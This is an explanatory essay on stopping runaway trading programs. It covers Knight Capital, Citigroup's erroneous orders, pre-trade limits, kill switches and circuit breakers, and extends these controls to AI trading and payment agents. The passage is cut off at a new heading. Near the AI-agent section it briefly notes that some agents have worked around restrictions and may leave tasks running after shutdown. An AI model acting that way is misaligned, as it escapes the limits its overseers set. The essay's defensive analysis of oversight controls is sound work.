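The same kind of failure is easier to see when it happens slowly. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. About once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to undercut it slightly. The other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's, perhaps because that seller did not own a copy and would have had to buy one. Together, the two rules raised the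 price by about 27% a day, and it reached $23,698,655.93 before anyone stepped in. Because the programs adjusted their prices only once a day, Eisen had time to work out both formulas while the price was still climbing. If they had adjusted every millisecond, the price of a $100 book would have passed that peak in about a twentieth of a second.

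## Limiting and stopping a single firm's programs

The 2010 crash occurred without a malfunctioning program, but in 2012 a single faulty one nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August, its software bought and sold far more shares than customers had ordered, and the firm lost over $460 million.

### The eighth server

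The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in its order router. The router split large "parent" orders from other parts of the firm into small "child" orders for the exchanges. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

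In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

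The scheme began on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails reporting a router error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

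Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open, but it was in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. The router kept trading while the technology team searched for the fault. During the search, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Knight lost $460 million on these positions, and other Wall Street firms had to rescue it.

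### What each minute cost

A simple formula gives the cost of a runaway program:

loss = loss rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $170,000 a second. At that rate, an automatic stop after five seconds would have limited the loss to about $850,000.

The even rate is a simplification, because Knight's losses came from positions that it did not build up evenly. The first five seconds probably cost less than that rate implies, since only one server was faulty then and exiting a $12 million position moves prices much less than exiting a $6.65 billion one.

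The formula also helps show where the 45 minutes went. Senior staff noticed the position almost immediately, so Knight spent nearly all the time deciding what to do and doing it. Knight had no rule about when to disconnect a faulty system, and its staff tried to find the cause first, although they could have unplugged the router without knowing it. Finding the cause can take far too long. The data firm Nanex studied Knight's trades to the millisecond and concluded that Knight had released its testing software onto the live market. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, called this the most compelling explanation available. The SEC published the real cause more than fourteen months after the event.

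Each safeguard reduces a different part of the formula. A cap on the number of orders per second lowers the loss rate. A good alert shortens the time to notice, and letting junior staff stop a program without asking shortens the time to decide. A kill switch, which cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones, shortens the time to stop. A limit on the total position instead restricts how much the firm can have at risk, however long its staff take to react.

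Knight had set such a limit, a maximum of $2 million for the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. If Knight's positions grew at an even rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and a working limit would have taken effect within the first second.

### The checks an order meets

Pre-trade limits are automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market. Suppose a share trades at $50 and a firm's program sends its broker an order to buy 4,000 shares at $50.10, or $200,400 in all. The order might pass through four checks:

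1. The price check rejects orders more than 5% away from the market price. It would catch someone who typed 501.0 instead of 50.10.
2. The size check rejects orders for more than 10,000 shares or $500,000.
3. The rate check rejects an order if the program has already sent 100 in the past second, or if the order looks like a copy of a recent one.
4. The exposure check adds the order to what the firm already holds and what its open orders could add. If the firm holds $6 million of shares and has open orders to buy another $3.9 million, the new order would take the total just over a $10 million limit, so the check rejects it.

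An exposure check that ignored open orders would count only $6.2 million and let the order through. Knight's position limits for its trading groups also ignored open orders.

A firm needs several kinds of check because each misses some errors. Knight's average trade on 1 August was for about 100 shares, so a size check would not have caught the error. Knight did have a price check that blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, and the 212 orders had arrived before then. A rate check or an exposure check would have stopped the router. So would a comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router, since 212 orders should not produce four million trades.

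If an order passes every check and something still goes wrong, the firm can use the kill switch to block new orders. The switch does not sell shares the firm already holds. If a market maker's program has just bought shares and not yet hedged them, the switch blocks the hedge and leaves the firm exposed if the price falls. A less restrictive version blocks only orders that would increase the firm's position, but it relies on an accurate record of that position, and the fault may be in the software that keeps the record.

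Blocking an order can itself cause a loss. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes a case at Citigroup in May 2018. A client moving its holdings from another bank wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. Each order was above the exchange's €20 million limit, so the exchange rejected both, as intended. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got an order for two million shares into the closing auction, with no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

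Checks also slow a firm down in races against its rivals, which is a good reason to make them compulsory for everyone.

### Who holds the controls

Most traders reach an exchange through a broker that is a member. Before 2010, some US brokers let fast clients send orders under the broker's name without passing through the broker's checks, which was known as naked access. The SEC ended this practice with its market access rule, 15c3-5.

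The rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to keep the financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control". The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains what this means in practice. The broker can use software from an exchange or an independent supplier, but not from the client whose orders it is checking or a company tied to that client. Only the broker may change a limit during the day. The checks before a trade must be automatic if any electronic system helps to carry it out.

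The European Union's technical standard for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, took effect in January 2018 and is more specific.

| | US rule 15c3-5 | EU standard RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Brokers with access to an exchange | Firms that trade by algorithm, and brokers that give clients direct access |
| Price and size | Reject orders outside appropriate limits | Price limits, plus a maximum value and volume for each order |
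| Rate | Reject duplicates and excessive orders over a short period | Limit messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
| Exposure | Credit limit for each client and capital limit for the broker | Market and credit risk limits |
| Kill switch | Not mentioned | Ability to cancel all open orders immediately |
| Alerts | Immediate reports of trades to surveillance staff | Alerts within five seconds of the event |
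| Who may change a client's limits | The broker | The broker |
| Review | Yearly, with certification by the chief executive | Yearly, with approval by senior management |

Neither rule sets specific limits. A US broker chooses its own numbers and must be ready to explain to the SEC how they meaningfully restrict its risk. This makes sense because a limit that suits a pension fund would be useless for a market maker. It also means a firm can have every required control but set them all too loosely to be effective.

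The US rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. According to the SEC, Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The yearly certificate that the chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and neither he nor anyone else noticed that this fell short of what the rule required.

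Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can have added little to the firm's reasons for being careful. The rule's main strength is that a client cannot loosen its own limits. But Knight was the broker and the router was its own, so no separate firm stood between the faulty program and the exchange.

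RTS 6 comes closer to covering this case. It requires a trading system to shut down after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. If Knight had used such a control on Power Peg, the router would have stopped without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

### $444 billion by mistake

Britain kept the RTS 6 requirements after leaving the EU, so Citigroup's London traders were working under detailed rules when one of them made an error on 2 May 2022. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial markets regulator, gives an unusually complete account of how existing controls can fail.

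The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. A tool for putting the order together was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly in the order system and typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system created an order for 58 million units of a share index, each worth $7,684, for a total of about $444 billion.

The trader checked the order's value in one other field. That field normally showed the quantity multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price instead. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

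The system then showed a pop-up with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible, and the trader would have had to scroll through 39 more screens to read the rest. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most were soft blocks, which a trader can. One soft block applied to the order's total value but could not show it, because that value also depended on the missing price. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A last pop-up gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

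| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Total | 349 | $444 billion (parts don't add up exactly because of rounding) |

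Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, just under 14 minutes after trading began. A broad index of European shares fell by over 4% within the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute, and the two British regulators later fined it almost £62 million. The execution program was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day. Nobody had chosen that setting as a safeguard, but the damage would have been far worse if the program had sold everything at once.

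The hard blocks let so much through mainly because they checked the order for each stock separately. They allowed orders of up to $2 billion each, and the average order in the basket was $1.3 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. That block would have stopped the whole basket, but Citigroup did not install it in London until eleven days after the error.

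Citigroup's execution system also suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Citigroup raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets turbulent, and did not review it again until after the error. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, advises firms to make sure that temporary changes like this revert to their earlier values. The simplest way to do that is to give every temporary change an expiry date.

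The bank's monitoring staff did little better than its software. The team that normally watched the bank's own orders had handed over to another desk six minutes before the error, because of planned leave. Within six seconds of the start of trading, 284 alerts about very large orders appeared on that desk's system. The staff there did not escalate them and were instead calling other trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

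The trader was the first to notice, about ten minutes into the sale, when a risk screen showed a rapidly growing bet against European shares. Cancelling the sale took several attempts and about three more minutes.

### Why people supervise fast programs badly

Citigroup's staff were probably no less careful than most. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task partly because people are unreliable, but leave people to deal with whatever the designers could not foresee, which is the hardest part of the job. The better the automation works, the less practice its operators get. Bainbridge also cited evidence that people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where very little happens. And when a computer is used because it decides faster than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes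 them.

Baxter and Cartlidge compared high-frequency trading with chemical production and flying. In a chemical plant, physics and chemistry restrict how fast some processes can run. An airport has a limited number of runways, so planes have to wait their turn. Trading programs have no such natural limit, so a firm has to create one by capping the number of orders.

In 2012, Cartlidge and a colleague ran laboratory experiments in which people traded against programs in a very simple market. A bug made the programs trade at prices that were far from sensible, and nobody noticed until the researchers analysed the data afterwards.

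Poor displays make monitoring harder. Knight's main risk screen produced no alerts and did not show the limits, so anyone watching it had to remember them. It also lagged during heavy trading, when it was most needed.

Too many warnings can be as bad as none. If a trader gets 20 soft warnings a day and only one in 10,000 is about a real mistake, the trader can override every warning for about two years and, on average, miss only one real mistake. Overriding them is then a reasonable habit, and a pop-up with 711 warnings looks like a longer list of the usual ones. It helps to show the largest problem first. Citigroup's monitoring system did not do this in 2018, and staff worked through alerts in sequence regardless of size.

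Even with better displays, a person is too slow to stop a program that loses $170,000 a second. At that average rate, Knight would have lost about $5 million if someone had taken ten seconds to notice the fault, ten to decide and ten to press a kill switch. People can set the limits beforehand, when they have time to think, and decide afterwards when it is safe to resume, but the stop itself has to be automatic.

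FMSB, the industry standards body, says the people who write, use and manage trading systems should be accountable for what those systems do. Accountability gives them a good reason to set sensible limits, but it can't make them react faster once something has gone wrong.

### Limits for AI agents

Regulators have begun to apply the same reasoning to AI trading agents. At a European Central Bank event in June, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said it was unrealistic to expect a person to review each action at the speed these agents trade, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. The options under consideration include kill switches.

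Published designs for AI trading agents mostly lack independent limits and ways to stop trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs based on large language models. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven came with code, but none of that code enforced loss or position limits outside the model. The code also could not place real orders, which makes the missing controls less alarming, but they would matter if someone connected one of these designs to a brokerage account and assumed that it included safeguards. That is a real possibility, since the most popular design has over 100,000 stars on GitHub, and the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026.

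The researchers also tested such controls. They gave three language models a fake headline about a share, and all three sold their entire holding. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved the same way, one fake headline caused a crash every time. The crashes disappeared when the researchers added hard loss limits outside the model and a halt that did not need the model's approval. This result comes from a simulation, but keeping the controls outside the model makes sense regardless, because a model that has been fooled by a headline is badly placed to judge whether it should stop selling.

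Banks may not be much better prepared. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting model failures. The figure combines the two gaps, so it doesn't show how many banks couldn't stop a model.

Most AI agents don't trade, but the same checks carry over to many other tasks. For an agent that pays a company's suppliers, they might look like this:

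| Check in trading | Equivalent for an agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|
| Price | Reject a payment that differs from the agreed amount by more than 2% |
| Size | Reject any payment above $5,000 |
| Rate | Allow 60 payments a minute, and only one for each invoice |
| Exposure | Stop when the day's payments reach $20,000, including those still waiting to go out |
| Kill switch | Withdraw the agent's access to the bank account and cancel the waiting payments |

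Suppose a fault makes this agent send a $400 payment every two seconds. If an employee takes ten minutes to notice, fifteen to decide what to do and five to stop it, the company loses $360,000. The daily limit alone would stop the agent after 100 seconds, when it had sent $20,000. The limit on payments per minute would not help, because the agent sends only 30 a minute. The rule of one payment per invoice would catch the fault on the second payment if the agent kept paying the same invoice, but not if it was inventing new ones.

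The bank should enforce these limits because it stands between the agent and the money, as a broker stands between a trader and the exchange. Writing "never spend more than $20,000 a day" in the agent's instructions is a weaker control, because the same model that makes the mistake would also determine whether the instruction applies. The agent should not be able to change the bank's settings either, especially since some agents have worked around restrictions that got in the way of a task.

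Payments are easier to limit than most agent actions because a bank can add them up and compare the total with a cap. There is no obvious way to add a deleted customer record to a badly worded e-mail. A company can still cap each kind of action separately, for example by allowing an agent to delete 50 files a day, but the right cap depends on which files they are. One leaked password can do more harm than a thousand deleted drafts, so for some actions the only safe rule is to require a person's approval every time.

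Stopping an agent can also be harder than stopping a trading program. An agent may have written other programs, scheduled tasks for later or passed work to other agents, all of which can continue after someone shuts down the model. Knight's technician missed one server out of eight, and a company that doesn't keep track of what its agents have set up could easily miss more. It is safer to withdraw the passwords and access keys that all this work depends on. A company can test the withdrawal by pressing the switch on a quiet day and then trying to make a one-cent payment with each of the agent's old keys.

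## Pausing a whole market

A kill switch stops one firm's programs, so it is little help when many firms are selling at once. Exchanges handle that case with circuit breakers, rules that pause trading for everyone when a measure, usually price, moves too far. On 6 May 2010, the fall in E-mini futures ended with a five-second pause.

### Five seconds in Chicago

The pause came from Stop Logic, a safeguard in the Chicago futures exchange's matching system. It is meant to interrupt the chains of sales that stop-loss orders can set off. If the triggered orders would move the price too far, the system stops matching orders for a few seconds. For the E-mini in 2010, the limit was 6 index points, or about half a percent.

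In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), the chairman of CME, which owned the exchange, described the last second before the pause to a US Senate subcommittee. At 2:45:27 p.m. New York time, the E-mini stood just under 1,070. Several sellers took it down to 1,062, which triggered a stop-loss order for 150 contracts. The contracts were worth about $8 million, a trivial amount for this market on a normal day, but selling them lowered the price to 1,060.25 and triggered more orders, which lowered it to 1,059. A second order for 150 contracts then took the price to 1,056. More stop-loss orders were waiting, but the price had fallen 6 points from 1,062, and trading stopped.

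During the pause, traders could post new orders at a stated price and change or cancel old ones, but they could not trade or send new market orders. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange then reopened with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. This auction works like one round of a batch auction.

Suppose 300 contracts are waiting to be sold when the pause begins, and buyers want only 50 at each quarter-point step below 1,056. Without a pause, the sale would run through six steps and end at 1,054.50, perhaps triggering more orders on the way. If buyers post bids for 400 contracts at 1,056.75 during the pause, all 300 can sell at that price. The real market reopened at 1,056.75 and had reached 1,097 three minutes later.

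Nobody can study a market in five seconds, but trading programs can post a great many orders in that time. The pause also made it safer to post them. In a fast fall, the highest bidder buys first, before the price drops further, whereas in an auction everyone pays the same price, so a buyer loses nothing by bidding early. And because no trades took place during the pause, no new stop-loss orders could be triggered.

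CME Group credited the pause with the recovery, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. The timing supports the claim, since the price had been falling for thirteen minutes and turned almost exactly when trading resumed. However, this is only one case, and it involved a brief shortage of buyers. A five-second pause can fix that kind of problem, but it would not have helped if bad news had been driving the price down.

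### When only one exchange stops

Shares had no equivalent pause that day. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in individual shares after sharp moves, but other exchanges kept trading them. Duffy blamed this mismatch for some of the worst prices. The NYSE slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, and the shares reached their low 83 seconds later. It slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, and 104 seconds later shares sold for one cent.

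Pausing only one exchange can make a price fall further, because sell orders move to exchanges with fewer buyers. Suppose buyers are waiting for 8,000 shares within 1% of the current price on the main exchange and for 2,000 on a smaller one. Together they can absorb an order to sell 3,000. If only the main exchange stops, the order goes to the smaller one, uses up all 2,000 and pushes the price down by more than 1%. The lower price then triggers stop-loss orders, even though most of the buyers were on the main exchange and could not trade.

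Duffy's third example, the manufacturer 3M, hit its low almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in it, according to the times in the testimony. Diverted orders therefore don't explain that fall, and they can explain only part of what happened to shares that afternoon.

### Halts for the market and bands for each share

The United States now has two kinds of pause, and both apply to every stock exchange. One halts the whole stock market when the S&P 500 index falls too far below its previous close:

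| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, describes the several attempts it took to arrive at these numbers. The first rules, introduced in 1988 after the crash of the previous October, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 and 400 points. A 250-point fall was then about 12%. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the first trigger to 350 points, but the Dow had more than tripled, so a fall of just 4.5% set it off. Trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, prices fell further and trading stopped for the day. SEC staff found little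 sign that the market had needed a halt.

The exchanges switched to percentages and set the first trigger at 10%. This was too high to stop trading in 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading then, because the 10% trigger did not apply after 2:30 p.m. The present levels are a compromise meant to avoid both failures.

The second kind of pause, called limit up-limit down, covers individual shares. It sets a band around each share's recent price, and no venue may execute a trade outside it. For most large companies the band extends 5% above and below a reference price, which is roughly the average over the past five minutes. The reference price changes only when that average differs from it by at least 1%.

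The LULD Plan, the exchanges' agreement behind the system, uses the example of a share at $25.00, whose band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If a large seller sells to every buyer within the band, the cheapest shares on offer may then cost $23.75, the lower limit, while the best remaining bid is $23.70, which nobody may accept because it is below the band. The share is then in a "limit state". If buyers take everything on offer at $23.75 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw it, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on all venues, which it can extend by another five minutes.

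The share then reopens with an auction on its listing exchange, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. If the auction price is $24.20, the new band runs from $22.99 to $25.41. The 15-second wait avoids a five-minute pause when one large order has briefly emptied the order book and new buyers are about to arrive.

Because the band follows the price, it responds to the speed of a fall and not to its size. A share that lost 1% a minute would be down by a quarter after half an hour without touching its lower limit. Market-wide halts, by contrast, are triggered by the total fall since the previous close, whether it took a second or all day.

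The *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the price bands. Some exchanges are preparing to trade overnight, and the SEC (2026) has approved bands for those hours too.

### 1,278 pauses in a day

The price bands had a hard test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the open. There were 1,278 trading pauses that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products (about three each on average), according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share.

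Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If a fund trades at $97 and the shares it holds are worth $100, they buy the fund and sell those shares. They can only do this if they know what the shares are worth. The NYSE opened many volatile shares partly by hand, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to the SEC staff study reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. According to a comment letter to the SEC, market makers' automated systems lacked the prices they needed. In the first minutes, the orders waiting in exchange-traded products were down more than 90% from normal, just as people were rushing to sell.

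In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) compared funds that paused with those that didn't. The quarter of funds whose waiting orders shrank most were five times as likely to pause as the quarter whose orders shrank least. When funds were ranked by how much their trading volume jumped, the top quarter were seven times as likely to pause as the bottom quarter. Missing share prices can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile even though all the Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

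Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reported that differences in how exchanges responded had made the trouble worse.

The market-wide halt was not triggered, although the largest S&P 500 fund fell 7.8% and the shares it held were down about 8% at live prices, both past the 7% trigger. The halt depended on the official index, which used only prices from each share's listing exchange. For shares that had not started trading there, the index used Friday's closing price, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%. The fund was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a halt may not have been needed. But the trigger had still missed a fall it was meant to catch, and the index's publisher later began using prices from all exchanges.

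### Four halts in March 2020

The alarm worked in March 2020, when the pandemic caused four market-wide halts in eight trading days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading in each of the four halts, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without doing harm. Prices did become steadier after trading resumed, but this is weaker evidence of a calming effect than it sounds, because prices usually become steadier after the first minutes of the day, when three of the four halts occurred. The report's conclusions also say that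 price swings returned to January's level, but its detailed discussion says this only of funds. Swings in share prices settled at the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks.

Studies with more formal methods have mixed results. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that price swings and spreads increased right after the halts, but so did trading volume and purchases of the hardest-hit shares. The finance professor Hui Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning beforehand and thinks it would probably have managed without the halts. Prices were falling because investors were absorbing real news. The halts clearly worked as designed, but it is much less certain that they left anyone better off.

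### China's four days and the magnet effect

China's experience was far worse. Its circuit breaker, which took effect on 4 January 2016, halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved by 5% and for the rest of the day at 7%. The first halt came at 1:12 that afternoon. Trading resumed at 1:27, and by 1:33 the market had closed for the day. On 7 January, both halts came within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, judge the halts on both days a failure.

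A likely cause is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell before it comes, bringing it closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect mathematically by comparing a market that has a circuit breaker with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Even without panicking, investors in the model become less willing to own shares when a halt is close, because they don't want to be stuck with shares they can't sell if worse news arrives. The price then has to fall until someone else is willing to take the shares, which makes a halt even more likely.

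A made-up example, much cruder than the model, shows the feedback. Suppose a share is worth $94 to investors who can sell it freely but $92 to investors who are locked in, and trading halts if the price falls to $93. If investors see a 10% chance of a halt, they will pay $93.80. Because that price is closer to $93, the chance rises to, say, 25%, and they will pay only $93.50. At 50% they will pay $93, which triggers the halt without any news about the company.

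In this account, the pressure to sell before a halt depends heavily on how long the halt will last. Hardly anyone would sell at a loss to avoid being locked in for five seconds, but some would to avoid being locked in until the next morning. When China's market reopened after its first halt, sellers knew that another fall of two percentage points would lock them in overnight. In the US, the first two triggers are six points apart, and the second halts trading for only another 15 minutes.

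The evidence outside China is less clear. Chen and colleagues studied E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020 and found that, as the price approached a trigger, price swings grew at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. This matches the model, but a market that is already down 6% would usually be volatile even without a circuit breaker, because of whatever caused the fall. Very little data comes from close to the trigger. The Working Group counted only five days on which the S&P 500 fell 6% or more since the price bands began, all in March 2020.

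The Working Group took those days as evidence against the magnet effect. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% but turned back before reaching 7%. On the other four days it kept falling after the halt but never reached 13%. This shows only that the pull does not always bring the index to the threshold, which is consistent with the model. Better evidence comes from the World Federation of Exchanges, whose researchers found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March halts instead of rushing to sell. However, the federation may have an interest in defending halts, because it represents the exchanges that run them. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found evidence for the effect in Chinese index futures, where falls became more likely when a halt was imminent.

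The magnet effect seems to be real and to depend heavily on the circuit breaker's design. It was probably strong in China, where the triggers were close together and the second one left people unable to trade until the next day. Under the American rules, it has been too weak to detect with any confidence. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen advises setting triggers further out in markets that normally move more. China instead set a tighter first trigger than the American one, even though its market was more volatile.

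### What a useful pause needs

These cases suggest four requirements, and a pause that meets only three can still fail.

A market-wide halt needs a fast and reliable trigger. The index used for these halts updates once a second, which is fast enough to detect a 7% fall. That would have been too slow for the E-mini on 6 May 2010, when the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. Stop Logic detected that fall because it runs inside the matching system. In 2015 the index updated fast enough, but its values were wrong. The Working Group still called it a single point of failure in 2021, because one company ran all three data centres that calculated it. The publisher said it would arrange an independent calculation.

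Chen recommends basing pauses on direct signs that a market is malfunctioning instead of on price alone. Stop Logic comes close to this because it reacts to orders that are about to run through a nearly empty order book. Bad news can cause a large fall without triggering Stop Logic, as long as enough buyers are waiting at each price.

Whoever calls the pause needs authority over every venue. The price bands solved this for shares, but futures halts were still partly manual in March 2020. CME did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff listened for the NYSE to announce each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Around 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps. This did no obvious damage, but on 6 May 2010 the E-mini fell 1.7% in only 14 seconds.

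For a pause to be safe, things must not get worse while everything is stopped. Shares meet this condition fairly well, because investors still own them after a 15-minute pause. But the pause does harm investors who need cash or want to reduce their risk, and anyone who relies on the missing price, as the funds' market makers did in 2015. Reopening has to be safe too. In March 2020, two exchanges limited how far a fund's price could move in the reopening auction and extended the auction if orders were too one-sided. Funds on those exchanges were less likely to pause again within half an hour than funds without this protection. Since October 2020, index futures have reopened five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a recent price to use.

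Finally, a pause helps only if someone can use the time. In 2010 the buyers were ready, and their programs needed only a few seconds to post orders. In March 2020 people did much of the work. The NYSE opened a call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses before each halt began and kept it open until everything was trading again. The exchanges had also tested the procedure four times a year. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, partly because everyone had practiced during the first three. China's 15-minute pause gave people enough time to think, but many seem to have decided to sell as soon as they could.

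### A switch for faulty AI models

In the June 2026 speech on AI agents, Breeden suggested that central banks explore whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She worried that agents responding in the same way to the same events could make a fall in the market much worse. The Bank of England has not proposed a rule on this.

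Existing circuit breakers already pause trading when the S&P 500 falls 7%, whether the sellers are people, simple programs or AI agents. A new switch would be most useful if it could stop only the orders from a faulty model, so that everyone else could keep buying. To do this, it would have to recognise those orders. British and European exchanges record which algorithm is behind each order, but not whether different firms' algorithms rely on the same AI company's model.

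The Bank of England set up the AI Consortium, a group of bankers, technology companies and academics, to discuss AI in finance. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members also asked at the February meeting whether a kill switch might disrupt critical functions, for example if shutting off a system impeded payments across the financial system. The minutes record members' views, not the Bank's policy.

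The objection is sound, because payments have no safe paused state. Suppose one company owes another £10 million by four o'clock, and the second needs the money to pay a third. A 15-minute pause at noon would be a nuisance, but the same pause at 3:55 would leave the first two companies in default through no fault of their own.

The effects of the switch depend heavily on where it sits. Imagine that several banks use the same AI model both to trade and to check payments for fraud, and the model starts selling shares for no good reason. If the model's provider shuts it down, the selling stops, but so do the fraud checks, and the banks must either hold up payments or send them unchecked. If the exchange blocks the model's orders instead, payments carry on. For banks that depend on the model, a shutdown by its provider would be an outage. At its June meeting, the consortium heard that trouble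 could spread between firms within minutes of an outage at an AI provider, according to a later set of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

Members also worried in February that AI agents might make decisions too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers. This is a serious concern for a switch that a person must decide to press, especially if the decision requires a conference call, but less so for automatic triggers. Stop Logic has already halted programs that react far faster than any current AI agent.

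In June, one member suggested kill switches for AI agents that influence large numbers of bank customers at once. If such agents all told people to move their savings out of the same bank, a freeze on withdrawals could cause a magnet effect, because customers who expected the freeze would want to get their money out first. Stopping the agents but letting customers move money themselves would give customers less reason to rush.

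## Testing how AI agents behave in markets

The high-frequency programs in the 2010 crash followed rules that people had written. An agent that learns from its own results may end up following a rule nobody wrote, and one that reasons in words may treat the same case differently on different days. Few agents of either kind seem to trade in live markets yet, so most of what researchers know about them comes from simulations.

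### Traders that learn to hold back

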